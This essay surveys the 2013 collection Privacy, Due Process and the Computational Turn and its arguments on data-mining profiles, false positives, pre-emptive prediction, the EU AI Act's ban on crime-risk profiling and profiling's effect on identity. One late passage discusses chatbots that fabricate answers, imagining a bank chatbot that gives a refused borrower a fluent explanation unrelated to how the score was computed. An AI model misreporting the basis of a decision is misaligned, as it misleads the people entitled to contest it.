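# Privacy, Due Process and the Computational Turn (2013), edited by Mireille Hildebrandt and Katja de Vries

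## The book, its authors and how profiling works

*Privacy, Due Process and the Computational Turn* (2013) is a collection of essays about legal protection for people when companies and governments use computers to sort them into categories and then act on the result. Its cases include behavioural advertising, profiling by intelligence services, search engines and personalised news feeds. The editors are Mireille Hildebrandt, who then held a chair in data protection and the rule of law at Radboud University Nijmegen, and Katja de Vries, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel. Routledge published the book with the subtitle *The Philosophy of Law Meets the Philosophy of Technology*.

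The book began as a seminar of the same name, which Hildebrandt, de Vries and Solon Barocas, who studies the ethics of data mining, held in Brussels on 26 January 2011. German librarians catalogued the book as a conference publication. Antoinette Rouvroy, who took part in the seminar, thanks the other participants in *Pour une défense de l'éprouvante inopérationnalité du droit* (2011) for the chance to test ideas for a forthcoming piece on "due process vs. the computational turn". That piece became Rouvroy's chapter in the book, *The end(s) of critique* (2012). Its subtitle instead opposes due process to "data-behaviourism", Rouvroy's term for predicting people's behaviour from data alone, without regard to their motives or their own account of themselves.

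De Vries worked at LSTS, the Brussels university's research centre on law, science, technology and society. LSTS also helped to organise the city's annual Computers, Privacy and Data Protection conference (CPDP), according to the programme of its third edition, *An Element of Choice* (2010).

### Terms

The computational turn is the shift to making decisions about people by matching and mining large amounts of data. Matching means comparing records from separate databases, such as tax returns and benefit claims. Mining means running algorithms over the records to find patterns that nobody specified beforehand. Mining can produce a profile, which is a set of correlated features, derived from many people's data, that an institution uses to predict something about one person or group. Suppose a bank finds that customers who move house often and withdraw cash late at night tend to miss repayments.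 The bank can apply this profile to a new customer who has never missed a payment. Profiling includes both building profiles by machine and applying them to people.

In American constitutional law, due process means that the state must follow fair procedures before it takes away someone's life, liberty or property. The book uses the phrase more broadly, to mean the effective ability to contest decisions that significantly affect one's life, many of which private companies make. Hildebrandt and de Vries describe it as a right to contest both how profiling systems categorise people and how they decide about them. Someone refused a loan can ordinarily dispute the facts in their file, but it is harder to dispute the category they were placed in, since they may not know it exists.

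Privacy and due process are closely linked in the book. In *Profiling Technologies and Fundamental Rights*, an introduction to the subject that one of the book's contributors co-wrote, Bosco, Creemers and colleagues (2015) describe how people lose control of both their data and the decisions that others base on it.

### The law in 2013

When the book appeared, the main European statute was the Data Protection Directive of 1995, which each member state had turned into national law. Its principle of data minimisation required organisations to collect and keep no more personal data than they needed for a stated purpose. Data mining gives analysts a reason to gather everything and settle the purpose later, because they cannot know in advance which data will correlate.

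Article 15 of the Directive gave people the right not to be subject to decisions that had legal or other significant effects and were based solely on automated processing that evaluated, for instance, their creditworthiness or conduct. Article 12 let them ask for the logic involved. Both rights had gaps. The word "solely" could exclude decisions in which an official signed whatever the computer proposed. The Directive also covered only personal data, meaning information about an identified or identifiable person. A pattern across a million customers isn't about anyone in particular until somebody applies it, so the stage at which an institution builds its categories could largely escape the rules.

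The book's authors were writing about a Directive in its last years and a replacement whose wording could still change. The European Commission had proposed that replacement, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in January 2012, and the Brussels conference of January 2013 took the theme *Reloading Data Protection*. By June 2014 the European Parliament had voted on the draft, but the Council, where the member states' governments sit, had yet to take a position. The Union adopted the GDPR in 2016 and has applied it since 2018.

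### Who asks what

The book opens with a short guide for "the hurried reader" and a chapter by de Vries, followed by three parts. The first part, on data science, has one chapter. The second, "Anticipating machines", covers how prediction affects people and the law, and the third covers forms of resistance and solutions.

| Part | Contributor and field | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Opening | Katja de Vries, law and philosophy | How can people live with machines that see the world differently? |
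| Data science | Martijn van Otterlo, machine learning | How do machines learn profiles from data? |
| Anticipating machines | Lorenzo Magnani, philosophy | What becomes of privacy when machines infer facts about a person? |
| Anticipating machines | Ian Kerr, law | What happens to due process when predictions decide who may act? |
| Anticipating machines | Elena Esposito, sociology | In what sense are computed forecasts a new kind of prophecy? |
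| Anticipating machines | Antoinette Rouvroy, legal philosophy | Can people still criticise a system that never addresses them? |
| Resistance and solutions | Finn Brunton, media studies, and Helen Nissenbaum, philosophy | When may people defend themselves with misleading data? |
| Resistance and solutions | Bert-Jaap Koops, law and technology | Should the law look harder at decisions and less at data collection? |
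| Resistance and solutions | Mireille Hildebrandt, law and philosophy | Can engineers build systems that show people how they are profiled? |

### Three robotic dogs

De Vries's chapter, which shares the book's title, opens with a parable about three robotic dogs and returns to it at the end. The playful parable introduces two problems. The first, which de Vries calls ecology, is how people are to coexist with the perceptions of machines. The second is pragmatism, where someone choosing between algorithms can say "whatever works best", but de Vries wants them to ask for whom it works and on which task.

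Some tools, such as a pencil or a pair of glasses, extend a person's own powers. A sniffer dog or a guide dog is more of a companion, because it picks up things that its handler cannot and the handler has to decide whether to trust it. According to de Vries, learning algorithms are both. They are like glasses in that people build them on familiar ways of reasoning and generalising, but the resulting models can surprise their users and change what they see.

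Profiling algorithms are also opaque, sometimes because companies treat them as business secrets but more often, de Vries argues, because running them produces sequences of calculations too complex to grasp or represent. The distinction matters for due process because a court can order a company to disclose a secret, but disclosure alone will not make the calculations intelligible to the person they concern.

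De Vries draws four lessons from the parable. A machine given general instructions for spotting similarities, rather than a definition of each class, gains some autonomy in what it perceives. Engineers can instruct machines to generalise in many ways, but none works in every situation. It is hard to tell which of two machine categorisations is correct. Finally, whether a solution is good is a political question with no objective answer.

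The third lesson is truer of some machines than of others. In unsupervised learning, the machine groups similar examples without being given right answers to learn from. A shop's customers may fall into five groups or nine, depending on how the analyst measures similarity, and the data alone may not settle which grouping is right. In supervised learning, each past example includes its outcome (this borrower repaid, that one did not), and an analyst can tell whether a new prediction was wrong by checking it against what later happens. But someone still chose which outcome to predict and how much each kind of mistake should count, and de Vries's question "for whom?" applies to those choices.

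In *Gatekeeping Algorithms with Human Ethical Bias*, van Otterlo (2018) recounts a small experiment by Birkbak and Carlsen that makes the same point with rankings. They ranked one small set of scientific papers three times, each time following a different company's stated mission. The Google version put the most cited papers first. The Facebook version favoured citations from an author's own co-authors, as the nearest thing to likes from friends, and the Twitter version favoured citations from everybody else. The three orders differed, but none contained a miscalculation, so an author who came last in one would have had to dispute the mission it was based on.

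### How a machine learns a profile

Van Otterlo's chapter explains the technical background for the book. The account that follows comes from van Otterlo's 2018 paper for archivists and librarians, which covers much of the same ground and cites the chapter repeatedly.

A bank's programmer might write a rule that refuses life insurance to women older than 60. The rule is exact, the computer applies it without error, and it plainly discriminates. A second rule might apply one function to the applicant's sex and another to the applicant's age, multiply the results, and refuse insurance if the product exceeds 3.78. Van Otterlo supposes that the two rules make exactly the same decisions. The second discriminates just as much, but a reader of the code can no longer see that, because the code does not explain what the functions do or why the threshold is 3.78. If the computer had learned the functions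 and the threshold from data, an inspector would also have to examine the data and the learning procedure.

Learning of this kind runs in stages. The designer first picks a model class, the general form that the answer will take. A simple one is a weighted sum:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₖxₖ

The x's are a person's recorded features, such as age, income or number of house moves, and the w's are weights still to be set. Next, the learning procedure uses the records of many past customers to adjust the weights until the scores match the known outcomes as closely as possible overall. The resulting weights are the profile. Last, the bank computes a score from a new person's features and acts on it, usually by comparing it with a threshold.

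Bias can enter at more than one of these stages. The choice of model class is a bias in the technical sense that it limits what the machine can find. A plain weighted sum cannot represent that frequent house moves mean something different for a student than for a pensioner, unless the designer adds a feature for the combination. A more flexible class can represent this, at the risk of fitting chance patterns in the particular records. The data are also biased, and that bias can shift as the population in the records changes. Models also differ in how easily people can inspect them. Van Otterlo describes the most powerful methods, such as deep learning, as very much like black boxes, while others take a form that makes it easier to explain a decision.

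The procedure matters for law because its weights are fitted to data about many people and then used to judge one person. A prediction may therefore be right on average but wrong for that individual, who has been placed in a group without being told. A service can instead ask users to state their preferences and build the profile from the answers. This works for film recommendations but is of little use to an insurer or a police force, because the people they profile have reasons to distort their answers.

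Profiling also produces information that people never disclosed. Van Otterlo cites work by Kosinski and colleagues, who predicted from people's Facebook likes whether they were gay or Muslim, and by Youyou and colleagues, who found that computers often judged personality better than friends and family did. A system might even detect depression in someone who is unaware of it. Data minimisation offers only partial protection, because each like is trivial and the person disclosed it willingly. Removing names does not guarantee anonymity either. In 2006 the internet company AOL released the search histories of some 650,000 users with numbers in place of names, and reporters soon identified one user from the searches alone.

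### One profile, a million people

A profile that is right on average can still be wrong about most of the people it flags. In a population of 1,000,000 that includes 100 offenders, a profile that flags 99% of the offenders and only 1% of everyone else would flag 99 offenders and 9,999 other people.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offenders | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Everyone else | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
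| Total | 10,098 | 989,902 | 1,000,000 |

The profile classifies 99% of the population correctly, yet only 99 of the 10,098 people it flags, or 0.98%, are offenders. Offenders are so rare that the 1% of innocent people it flags outnumber the 99% of offenders it flags. If 100,000 of the million were offenders, the same profile would flag 99,000 of them and 9,000 innocent people, so about 92% of those flagged would be offenders. For even half of the people flagged in the original population to be offenders, the profile could wrongly flag no more than about one innocent person in 10,100.

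The profile is still useful to an investigator with time for a second look, because a flag raises the chance that a given person is an offender from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 102. The harm to the 9,999 people wrongly flagged depends on what happens next. They may lose very little if a trained officer checks them discreetly, but they lose a good deal if they are refused a visa or their bank accounts are frozen. Correcting their files will not help them then, because every entry may be accurate. They would need to contest the inference itself, which requires knowing that it was made, what it was based on and how often such inferences are wrong.

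### Reception

At least two law journals reviewed the book. In the *Birkbeck Law Review* of April 2014, Devin Frank called the authors' discussions "well articulated, thought-provoking and fascinating", and singled out their treatment of the means that governments and corporations use, such as data mining and machine learning. Routledge chose the extract containing this praise for its page about the book, so it may omit any criticism Frank made.

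The *Cambridge Law Journal* followed in April 2017 with a review by Ann Kristin Glenster of Homerton College, also titled *Privacy, Due Process and the Computational Turn* (2017). The book was four years old by then, and the EU had already adopted the GDPR.

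## What prediction does to due process: Kerr, Esposito and Rouvroy

Three chapters in the book's second part examine what changes when institutions rely on prediction, even if it is accurate enough that few people are wrongly flagged. Ian Kerr (2013), in *Prediction, Pre-Emption, Presumption*, argues that prediction can undermine due process. Elena Esposito compares computed forecasts with prophecy. Rouvroy argues that such forecasts remove the occasions on which people answer for themselves.

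### Holmes's bad man

In 1897 Oliver Wendell Holmes Jr., later a US Supreme Court justice, advised law students to look at the law as a bad man would. Such a man cares nothing for ethics but wants to stay out of jail, so he only needs a lawyer to predict what the courts will do if he acts. He is a private person using predictions about institutions to plan his own life. In *Prediction, Presumption, Preemption*, a summary posted before the book came out, Kerr describes the reverse, in which machines now make predictions about individuals for the benefit of institutions.

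Kerr sorts predictions by what people use them for. People use consequential predictions to foresee the likely results of their own actions, as when an accountant warns a client that an auditor will reject a deduction. Preferential predictions are guesses about what someone will like, usually made to sell it to them, as when Amazon recommends books. Pre-emptive predictions are estimates of what would happen if a person were free to act, and somebody else uses them to decide whether to allow that person to act. Parole authorities make such predictions when they decide how closely to supervise people after release.

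One calculation can serve all these purposes. A borrower can use an estimate of default risk to decide whether a loan is wise, and the bank can use it to choose which credit card to advertise or to turn the borrower away. An inspector therefore cannot tell from the code alone whether a prediction is pre-emptive, and has to find out who acts on it.

Kerr explains why institutions want pre-emptive predictions by drawing on the German sociologist Ulrich Beck, who coined the term "risk society". Beck meant that societies had begun to organise themselves around managing risk, not that life had become more dangerous. Once an institution sees anyone as a possible risk, it will pay for early warnings and want to act on them. Kerr fears that gains in efficiency and reliability will then seem to justify shifting the law from penalties after the fact to prevention.

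### The no-fly list

Before no-fly lists, a government that suspected a traveller generally had to let them fly unless it had sufficient reason to believe they were committing an offence. Officials who compile a list from predictions can ground the traveller without evidence of any offence or a trial at which the traveller could respond. The traveller also has little to say in reply, because they can't use an alibi to disprove a prediction about their future conduct, as someone accused of a past crime could.

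The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which represented American Muslims on the US no-fly list, complained in 2015 that the government would not give them all its reasons for predicting misconduct. Two experts working for the ACLU found that the list's error rate was extremely high. In *Kashem v. Barr* (2019), a federal appeals court nevertheless upheld the government's revised procedures for challenging a listing.

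Kerr would object even if the government could cut the errors to almost nothing, because he reads the presumption of innocence broadly. Lawyers usually treat it as a rule about who has to prove what in a criminal trial. Kerr thinks it also gives a reason to limit what institutions may assume about people without their participation. On this view, due process limits what others may presume about a person, just as privacy limits what they may know. Improving a system's accuracy therefore doesn't settle whether its owner was entitled to make the presumption.

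Courts already refuse some inferences that are probably right. If 95 of the 100 people at a concert climbed the fence to get in, anyone in the crowd is probably guilty, but no criminal court would convict a person picked at random on that figure alone. In the *Test-Achats* case (2011), the EU's Court of Justice ended insurance premiums that differed by sex, although women live longer than men on average.

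But prevention isn't always punishment, and governments have long restricted people who have done nothing wrong. A health authority can quarantine a traveller who carries a dangerous infection, and in that case a more accurate test would resolve most of the complaint. Kerr's objection is more convincing when officials predict a choice, such as committing a crime, because the person can still decide against it.

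Kerr asks whether law should limit the predictions that institutions make about people without involving them, but he offers no concrete solution. One such limit would be a right to a hearing, after which an institution could keep any prediction it successfully defended. The law could instead forbid some predictions, however well an institution defends them.

### The ban in the EU's AI Act

The European Union has since banned one kind of prediction. Article 5(1)(d) of its AI Act, adopted in 2024, forbids selling or using an AI system to assess or predict the risk that a person will commit a crime, if the system relies solely on profiling that person or assessing their personality traits and characteristics. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025. Companies that break it risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

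The Act's preamble justifies the ban much as Kerr would. It cites the presumption of innocence and says that authorities should judge people on their actual behaviour. It lists features that cannot justify such a prediction by themselves, including nationality, place of residence, level of debt and type of car.

The exceptions are broad. Police may use AI to support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime if that assessment is already based on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to criminal activity. The ban also repeats the word "solely", which weakened Article 15 of the 1995 Directive. A system that predicts reoffending partly from a person's criminal record can therefore remain lawful as a "high-risk" system, for which the Act requires safeguards such as human oversight. The ban covers predictions about people, so it does not apply to forecasts of which streets will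 have burglaries. It also does not apply to systems that governments use exclusively for national security, which could exempt a European no-fly list. Because the ban concerns crime, banks may still predict who will default and employers may still predict who will resign.

### Forecasts as prophecy

Esposito's chapter, "Digital prophecies and web intelligence", places computed forecasts in a much longer history. Esposito made a similar comparison in a lecture on the future and uncertainty in digital society, which HIIG, an internet research institute in Berlin, discussed in a 2018 response. Diviners and users of algorithms both process information to make claims about the future, and both practices depend on faith. Esposito also asked, provocatively, who the priests of the algorithms are, meaning the people who know how to interpret their predictions.

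The comparison fits profiling in some respects. A diviner who read a sheep's liver before a battle did not need to believe the liver would cause victory, and a data miner can likewise act on a correlation without knowing its cause. Both also address single cases, whereas an eighteenth-century life insurer could estimate how many of its forty-year-old customers would die within the year but not which ones. People consulted a diviner about a particular voyage or marriage, and a bank uses a model to assess a particular applicant, although the model does this by comparing the applicant with many other people.

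The question about priests bears on due process. In court, a party can cross-examine an expert witness about the method behind an opinion. If an official relies on a score but cannot interpret it, cross-examining that official will reveal little about whether the score is right.

Prophecies can also affect what they foretell. Oedipus's parents abandoned him because of an oracle, which helped to fulfil its prediction. Pre-emption often has the opposite effect, because officials who act on a prediction prevent the event that would have tested it. If they keep a passenger off a plane and no attack follows, nobody can tell whether the passenger would have attacked. Rouvroy observes that this makes the proportion of false positives impossible to assess. A bank similarly can't tell whether the applicants it refuses would have repaid. It can lend to a few of them at random to find out, but an airport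 cannot run that experiment with suspected terrorists.

### Rouvroy's "reality" and "world"

Rouvroy distinguishes data behaviourism, or prediction from data alone, from older uses of statistics because data miners can start without a hypothesis. An epidemiologist who suspects that a well is spreading cholera, by contrast, collects data to test that suspicion.

Rouvroy considers some kinds of counting compatible with due process because they give people a common language for their disagreements. For example, officials who compare hospitals by waiting times have to agree on how to measure a wait, and a hospital can dispute the measure or use it to argue its own case. Profiling requires no such agreement, and it appeals to institutions because people seem too varied and unpredictable to interpret one by one.

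Rouvroy's argument next relies on the French sociologist Luc Boltanski's distinction between "reality" and "the world". "Reality" is what a society has put into categories and treats as settled, including the risks it can quantify. "The world" is whatever happens, including events nobody has a category for. Before the 1970s, for example, American law had no category of sexual harassment. Women's experience of it belonged to the world but not yet to legal reality, and campaigners could criticise the law by pointing to what it left out. Following the philosopher Michel Foucault, Rouvroy uses "critique" to mean challenging the categories themselves in this way, not merely complaining that an official put someone in the wrong one.

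According to Rouvroy, profiling makes the gap hard to see. A database holds only what someone has recorded in a form a computer can process, but profiles seem to emerge from the world by themselves, so nobody appears to have chosen them and nobody has to defend them. In Rouvroy and Stiegler's *The Digital Regime of Truth* (2016), the text of a 2014 talk by Rouvroy and part of the debate that followed, Rouvroy adds that analysts clean the data first, which strips out the context that gave each entry its meaning in somebody's life.

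### Tests that nobody has to face

Rouvroy thinks that profiling makes the usual ways of testing a claim, such as experiments in science and the questioning of witnesses in court, seem obsolete. Engineers do check that their systems work, but they also feed each outcome back into the data whether or not it fits the profile, so even a failed prediction helps to refine the system.

This underrates what machine-learning researchers do. They routinely hold back part of their records, count a model's errors on them, and discard models that do badly, so a failed prediction can lead them to reject a model as well as improve it. Rouvroy is more convincing when she argues that these tests compare data with other data, without involving the person to whom the bank or the police will apply the profile.

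### Government without a subject

For Rouvroy, to govern is to shape what other people can do, so advertisers, employers and insurers govern, as states do. Law governs by telling people what to do. The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham divided a law into a direction to the public and an instruction to the judge to punish anyone who disobeys. A driver can therefore break a drink-driving law, accept the risk, and later explain to a court that they were taking an injured child to hospital. If sensors in the car instead predict that the driver is drunk and stop the engine from starting, the driver has no rule to disobey and cannot explain the emergency to anyone.

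Rouvroy uses the term "algorithmic governmentality" for this way of governing, in which institutions adjust people's surroundings to predictions instead of addressing people through rules. The institutions work with fragments of data about individuals and patterns found across many people, and never ask the person for an explanation. Rouvroy expects profiling to produce less conformity than some scholars fear from surveillance that people know about, because people cannot adapt to a norm they cannot see. Instead, they lose the ability to act differently from what the profile predicts.

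In one of Rouvroy and Stiegler's hypothetical cases, a life insurer searches online support forums for victims of domestic violence, then raises their premiums or refuses to cover them because they are more likely to die early. The insurer is treating an early death that may never happen as if it had almost happened already, even though charging each customer for their own risk looks objective.

None of this assumes that people were once fully rational and self-governing. Rouvroy thinks such a person never existed outside legal theory, although the law needs the fiction. Like the philosopher Judith Butler, she thinks people become subjects by giving an account of themselves, even a false one, and court is one of the places where they can do so.

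Rouvroy therefore defends features of the law that are usually considered defects. Courts act late, work slowly and enforce rules imperfectly. The delay gives people time to put what happened into words and to argue about the rule as well as the facts, and imperfect enforcement leaves them able to disobey. The defence would be more persuasive if it addressed the people whom delay harms, such as prisoners awaiting trial, who might benefit more from a quick decision than from a long hearing.

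### Prediction before data mining

Much of what Kerr, Esposito and Rouvroy describe is older than the computational turn. In an article on race and the pre-emption of terrorism, Sharma and Nijjar point out that Western nations have a long history of preventing crime before it happens. In 1928 the Chicago sociologist Ernest Burgess scored Illinois parolees on 21 factors to predict who would break the terms of their release, and the state adopted such scores in the 1930s. Judges who set bail predict whether a defendant will flee. Insurers have set premiums by group for more than two centuries, generally without giving anyone a hearing.

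Kerr can accept this history, since the objection to pre-emption does not depend on pre-emption being new. Many of the older predictions also came with procedures. A parole board deals with someone whom a court has already convicted, and American courts hold a full hearing before they commit a person to a psychiatric institution as dangerous. Insurance is harder for Kerr to explain. If an insurer may refuse people because of their age without hearing from them, Kerr needs a reason why a bank may not refuse them because of their browsing history. The reason could be that customers know their age counts, or that browsing data reveal more about private life, but a rule based on either reason would be narrower than a general limit on presumptions.

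The objection applies least to Esposito's comparison, because it starts from a practice thousands of years old. The question of who can interpret a prediction applies to Burgess's 21 factors as much as to a neural network, although a parole board could at least read the factors.

The history is a bigger problem for Rouvroy, who calls algorithmic governmentality unprecedented. Burgess's parole scores also relied on correlations and could override a prisoner's own account. Rouvroy can reply that people chose Burgess's factors openly and could argue about them, and that a parole score did not change anyone's surroundings in real time. These differences are real, but they are differences of degree. People can also still contest decisions, since the travellers on the no-fly list got their case before judges, even if they lost.

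Rouvroy also declines to discuss whether the predictions are valid, arguing that what matters is what people stop doing when they rely on them. This is fair for part of the argument. The 2014 talk in Rouvroy and Stiegler describes systems that advise judges on early release. A judge who rejects the advice takes personal responsibility if the prisoner reoffends, so judges are strongly tempted to follow it. Those who give in may stop weighing the prisoner's own account, whether or not the score is accurate.

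The claim that algorithmic government deprives people of the ability to disobey, by contrast, is true only where the system works. A shop that misjudges its customers' wishes has little control over what they do. A bad prediction can still restrict someone, as when an airline turns away a harmless passenger, but the passenger's first complaint is that the prediction was wrong. To answer that complaint, a court has to examine whether the prediction was valid, a question Rouvroy sets aside.

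### Machines that converse

The systems discussed in the book mostly sorted people without talking to them, whereas chatbots talk to hundreds of millions of people. In *Beyond Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Esposito argues that chatbots have learned to take part in communication without understanding it. This is possible under the sociologist Niklas Luhmann's definition, by which communication succeeds when the recipient uses a message to form their own thoughts, whether or not these match the sender's. In *Answer engines and other communication partners* (2026), Esposito contrasts chatbots, which are themselves the user's communication partners, with search engines, which lead users to texts by human authors: "One communicates through Google Search, not with Google Search."

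Both articles are about communication rather than forecasting, and they do not undermine the comparison with divination, but they suggest a different attitude to opacity. Esposito observes that people cannot see into each other's minds either, yet they have developed ways of communicating, such as choosing whom to consult on which subject. That helps someone who can pick between a medical database and a gossip forum, but it is less useful to someone whom an institution has already judged, because that person did not choose the system and usually cannot switch to another.

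Esposito's account also gives institutions a reason to be cautious about using chatbots to explain their decisions. She attributes fabricated answers to the system having to respond even when its data are inadequate. A borrower who is refused a loan and asks why might then receive a fluent explanation unrelated to how the bank calculated the score. The bank could prevent this by tying the chatbot's answers to a record of the calculation.

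Rouvroy's recent titles continue themes from the 2013 chapter. The University of Namur lists a 2025 discussion paper in preparation called *Algorithmic Realism: An Eclipse of the Common*, and the chapter had already used "the common" to mean the space in which people address one another through language. The university also lists Rouvroy as a contributor to a 2023 press comment titled "We are not ready for manipulative AI".

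Chatbots, however, complicate Rouvroy's claim that algorithmic government never addresses anyone, because they address users in words and can ask for their reasons. For due process, it matters whether the user's answer can change the outcome. If a bank's chatbot replies sympathetically while a separate model refuses the loan, nothing the customer says affects the decision, and Rouvroy's description still applies. If the customer explains that they missed payments during a stay in hospital, and the bank's system reopens the decision for that reason, the description no longer applies.

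## What profiling does to a person's identity: de Vries and Magnani

Kerr and Rouvroy are concerned with how institutions treat the people they profile. De Vries and Lorenzo Magnani ask whether profiling also changes how those people see themselves. De Vries gave her fullest answer before the book, in *Identity, profiling algorithms and a world of ambient intelligence* (2010), an article she wrote at LSTS. She argues that people form their identities partly from profiles, whereas many people would assume that a profile is a copy, good or bad, of an identity the person already has.

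### Ambient intelligence

Ambient intelligence is a vision of everyday surroundings full of connected devices that recognise people and anticipate their wishes. It grew out of "ubiquitous computing", which the computer scientist Mark Weiser proposed at Xerox in 1988. The electronics company Philips launched the term "ambient intelligence" ten years later. In a chapter of Abbas and Dervin's *Digital Technologies of the Self* (2009), de Vries recounts that Weiser imagined devices working in the background like quiet butlers. In de Vries's example, a coffee machine recognises who is making coffee and alerts the bathroom that this person will want a shower in about 20 minutes.

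A coffee machine that serves each person differently needs profiles of its users. De Vries expected designers to borrow collaborative filtering from online shops such as Amazon. This method predicts what a customer will like from that customer's past behaviour and the behaviour of others who made similar choices. In 2010, homes with such machines were still mostly at the design stage.

### Sameness and selfhood

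The article came out of FIDIS, a European research project on the future of identity in the information society. Parts of it build on the project's 2009 report, *Where idem-identity meets ipse-identity*, which Hildebrandt, Koops and de Vries edited. The Latin terms come from the French philosopher Paul Ricoeur. Idem-identity is what I am, meaning my sameness over time and with others, and ipse-identity is who I am, or selfhood.

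In an earlier report, FIDIS used the terms idem-identity and ipse-identity to separate what computers can record about a person from what they cannot. Idem-identity was a static description based on such things as a name, fingerprints and patterns of behaviour. Ipse-identity was fluid, and identification technologies could not capture it. De Vries keeps the distinction but, drawing on three philosophers, argues that technology plays a part in both.

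The first is Giorgio Agamben, who developed an idea of Foucault's. Agamben uses the word "apparatus" for anything that can steer what living beings do, say or think, from prisons and schools to pens, mobile phones and language itself. People acquire a sense of who they are through their struggle with apparatuses. De Vries gives the example of border control, where a traveller who rarely thinks about nationality joins the queue for foreigners and becomes a foreigner, although the guards only meant to check passports. Being a foreigner makes some things easier to do than others, without dictating what the traveller does next.

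Agamben's account explains how someone becomes a foreigner, but not what it is like to be one. For that de Vries turns to Ricoeur, who models selfhood on making a promise. A woman who promises to look after her father commits herself to doing so even if her feelings change, so a list of her present traits cannot explain the commitment. De Vries insists that ipse-identity is idem-identity that a person has taken on as their own, not a second self hidden behind it. Somebody has to know that others class her as a woman before she can ask what being a woman means for her. Ricoeur also thinks people cannot see themselves directly by looking inward and have to take a long detour through things outside them.

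De Vries uses Bernard Stiegler's work to explain what those outside things are. Stiegler distinguishes three kinds of memory. The first is genetic, and it preserves the history of an animal's ancestors. The second is held in the nervous system, as when Pavlov's dogs learned to salivate at a bell. Humans also have a third kind, technical memory, which is whatever survives them in objects and practices, such as books, recordings and tools. Even a clay pot passes on something of how people lived, although the potter didn't make it for that purpose.

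An American, for instance, learns to be American from songs at primary school, a passport and television series. The past they learn about this way is theirs by inheritance, but they never lived it, so it does not quite fit, and no song or passport can determine what it means to be American here and now. In de Vries's reading, the inheritance supplies the idem-identity, and people feel their ipse-identity where that inheritance does not fit.

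If de Vries is right, a customer profile helps make up a person's identity, as the songs and the passport do, and there is no finished identity behind it to compare it with. Her chapter in Abbas and Dervin illustrates this with a stolen credit card. You keep your identity as a credit card holder after the theft, but you would lose it if you woke up in a world where nobody knew what a credit card was.

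The argument shows that some technology always helps to form identity, but not that any particular profile does. A profile that nobody sees and that a shop deletes within the hour may not affect how the customer thinks of herself. De Vries accepts that no specific prediction is possible without more detail about the particular systems involved.

### Why a wrong identification can work

De Vries can't check profiles against a true identity, so she judges an identification by whether it is "felicitous", meaning that it has a productive result. A system that mistakes a child for an adult may do better than one that gets the age right, because the child enjoys being taken seriously. The child may even start to behave more like an adult, which makes the identification slightly more accurate.

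Something similar happened to the computer scientist Michael Mozer, who lived with a heating and lighting system that learned the household's routines to keep people comfortable while using as little energy as possible. Mozer found himself coming home earlier because he felt that the house was expecting him by 8 pm. Ideally, he said, the house would learn the residents' habits and the residents would become more regular to suit the house. Someone who measured only the accuracy of the system's predictions could not tell how much of it came from Mozer adapting to the house.

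De Vries also imagines a billboard that entertains people at a bus stop. It plays romantic music to two ten-year-olds and shows toy advertisements to an embracing couple. Both identifications are wrong, but the people waiting may have more fun working out why than they would have had with the right advertisements. The mistakes stop being funny if the billboard keeps repeating them. If a bus mistakes a child for an adult and charges the adult fare, the child needs a way to overrule it. So whether an identification is felicitous depends on what the device is for, how transparent it is, whether people can correct it and how much they start conforming to it in advance.

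Felicity is a better standard for tastes and habits than for ages, debts or criminal records. In the bus fare example, the child's age does not depend on the ticket machine, and the complaint is that the machine got it wrong. Felicity also leaves open whose purposes count, since a shop may be content with identifications that work most of the time even if they serve a particular customer badly.

De Vries (2016) returned to the problem in *Some legal conundrums in relation to machines that produce differences and similarities*, a talk at the IT University of Copenhagen. She argued that correct predictions on a standardised database are not enough, because the distinctions a machine draws have to work in a living world. In her slides, she then asked whether the world those distinctions create is one we want to live in. That is a more demanding test than whether a user is pleased, and engineers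 cannot settle it by measurement.

### Three possible effects

De Vries describes three ways in which living among such devices might affect people's sense of identity. The first is that nothing really changes. Supermarket shelves are already designed for a customer of average height, and shoppers tend to pick what is at eye level. The racks also suggest a route, which most people follow. A smart trolley that directs you left for your favourite coffee does the same kind of thing. But de Vries notes that the trolley adapts much faster than the shelves and can draw far finer distinctions between shoppers.

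The second possibility is that people can no longer recognise themselves in the categories that machines put them in. De Vries compares this to the party game in which you have a name stuck to your forehead and everybody can read it except you. She gives four reasons why profiling might resemble the game:

1. The categories are statistical. A passenger whom a system groups with 199 hypothetical terrorists may have no idea what they have in common. A crude stereotype at least gives its target something to accept or reject.
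2. Devices do the thinking ahead. If a trolley plans the shopping and another gadget plans the exercise, people may get out of the habit of asking what they want, much as calculators weaken mental arithmetic.
3. The categories don't last. A shop keeps a distinction only while it makes money, which may not be long enough for anyone to identify with it.
4. The devices are hidden and pool data from many settings, so people cannot easily work out why they were treated in a certain way, or even notice that they were.

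The second reason is the weakest, and de Vries herself objects to it. She points to Stiegler's view that people have always relied on their surroundings, such as calendars, to plan ahead. She also doubts that anyone would lose their identity altogether, because people would still form identities among friends and family. Being "an algorithmically anticipated person" might even become an identity, which some would embrace and others reject.

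In the third scenario, profiling makes people notice that their identities were never entirely their own. People are barely aware of an identity that nobody questions, and it can take an upheaval to make them feel it. De Vries suggests that being German must have been less problematic in 1933 than in 1946. She does not expect smart devices to shake any one identity like that. But a shop that openly tells customers what similar people bought may lead them to suspect that their tastes have always come partly from others, a point Ricoeur and Stiegler argue at book length.

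The second scenario depends on hidden profiles and the third on visible ones, so both could happen to the same person. Someone might smile at an online bookshop's recommendations and later that day be searched at an airport because of a score they aren't told about.

### Categories nobody can object to

De Vries thinks this matters because of discrimination. Suppose a library advises every visitor with a score above 55 to go to the third floor, where they are most likely to find something they like. The advice seems personal and helpful, but the third floor may be where the library keeps its outdated books and sends visitors it expects to be noisy.

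People harmed by an old-fashioned category usually know about it and can reject the label or organise under it, as gay rights campaigners did, but the visitors on the third floor have no name for what they share. De Vries concludes that how people experience their identity helps determine whether discrimination becomes a public issue, since people rarely worry about categories they have not noticed. She does not think all profiling makes discrimination worse. For instance, an analysis of school records might discredit a stereotype by showing that blondes and brunettes get the same grades.

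A regulator with access to a bank's records can detect discrimination that victims haven't noticed, by comparing how often the bank refuses women and men. This works much less well for groups that only the model has identified, because the regulator would not know which comparison to make, and the law may not protect those groups anyway.

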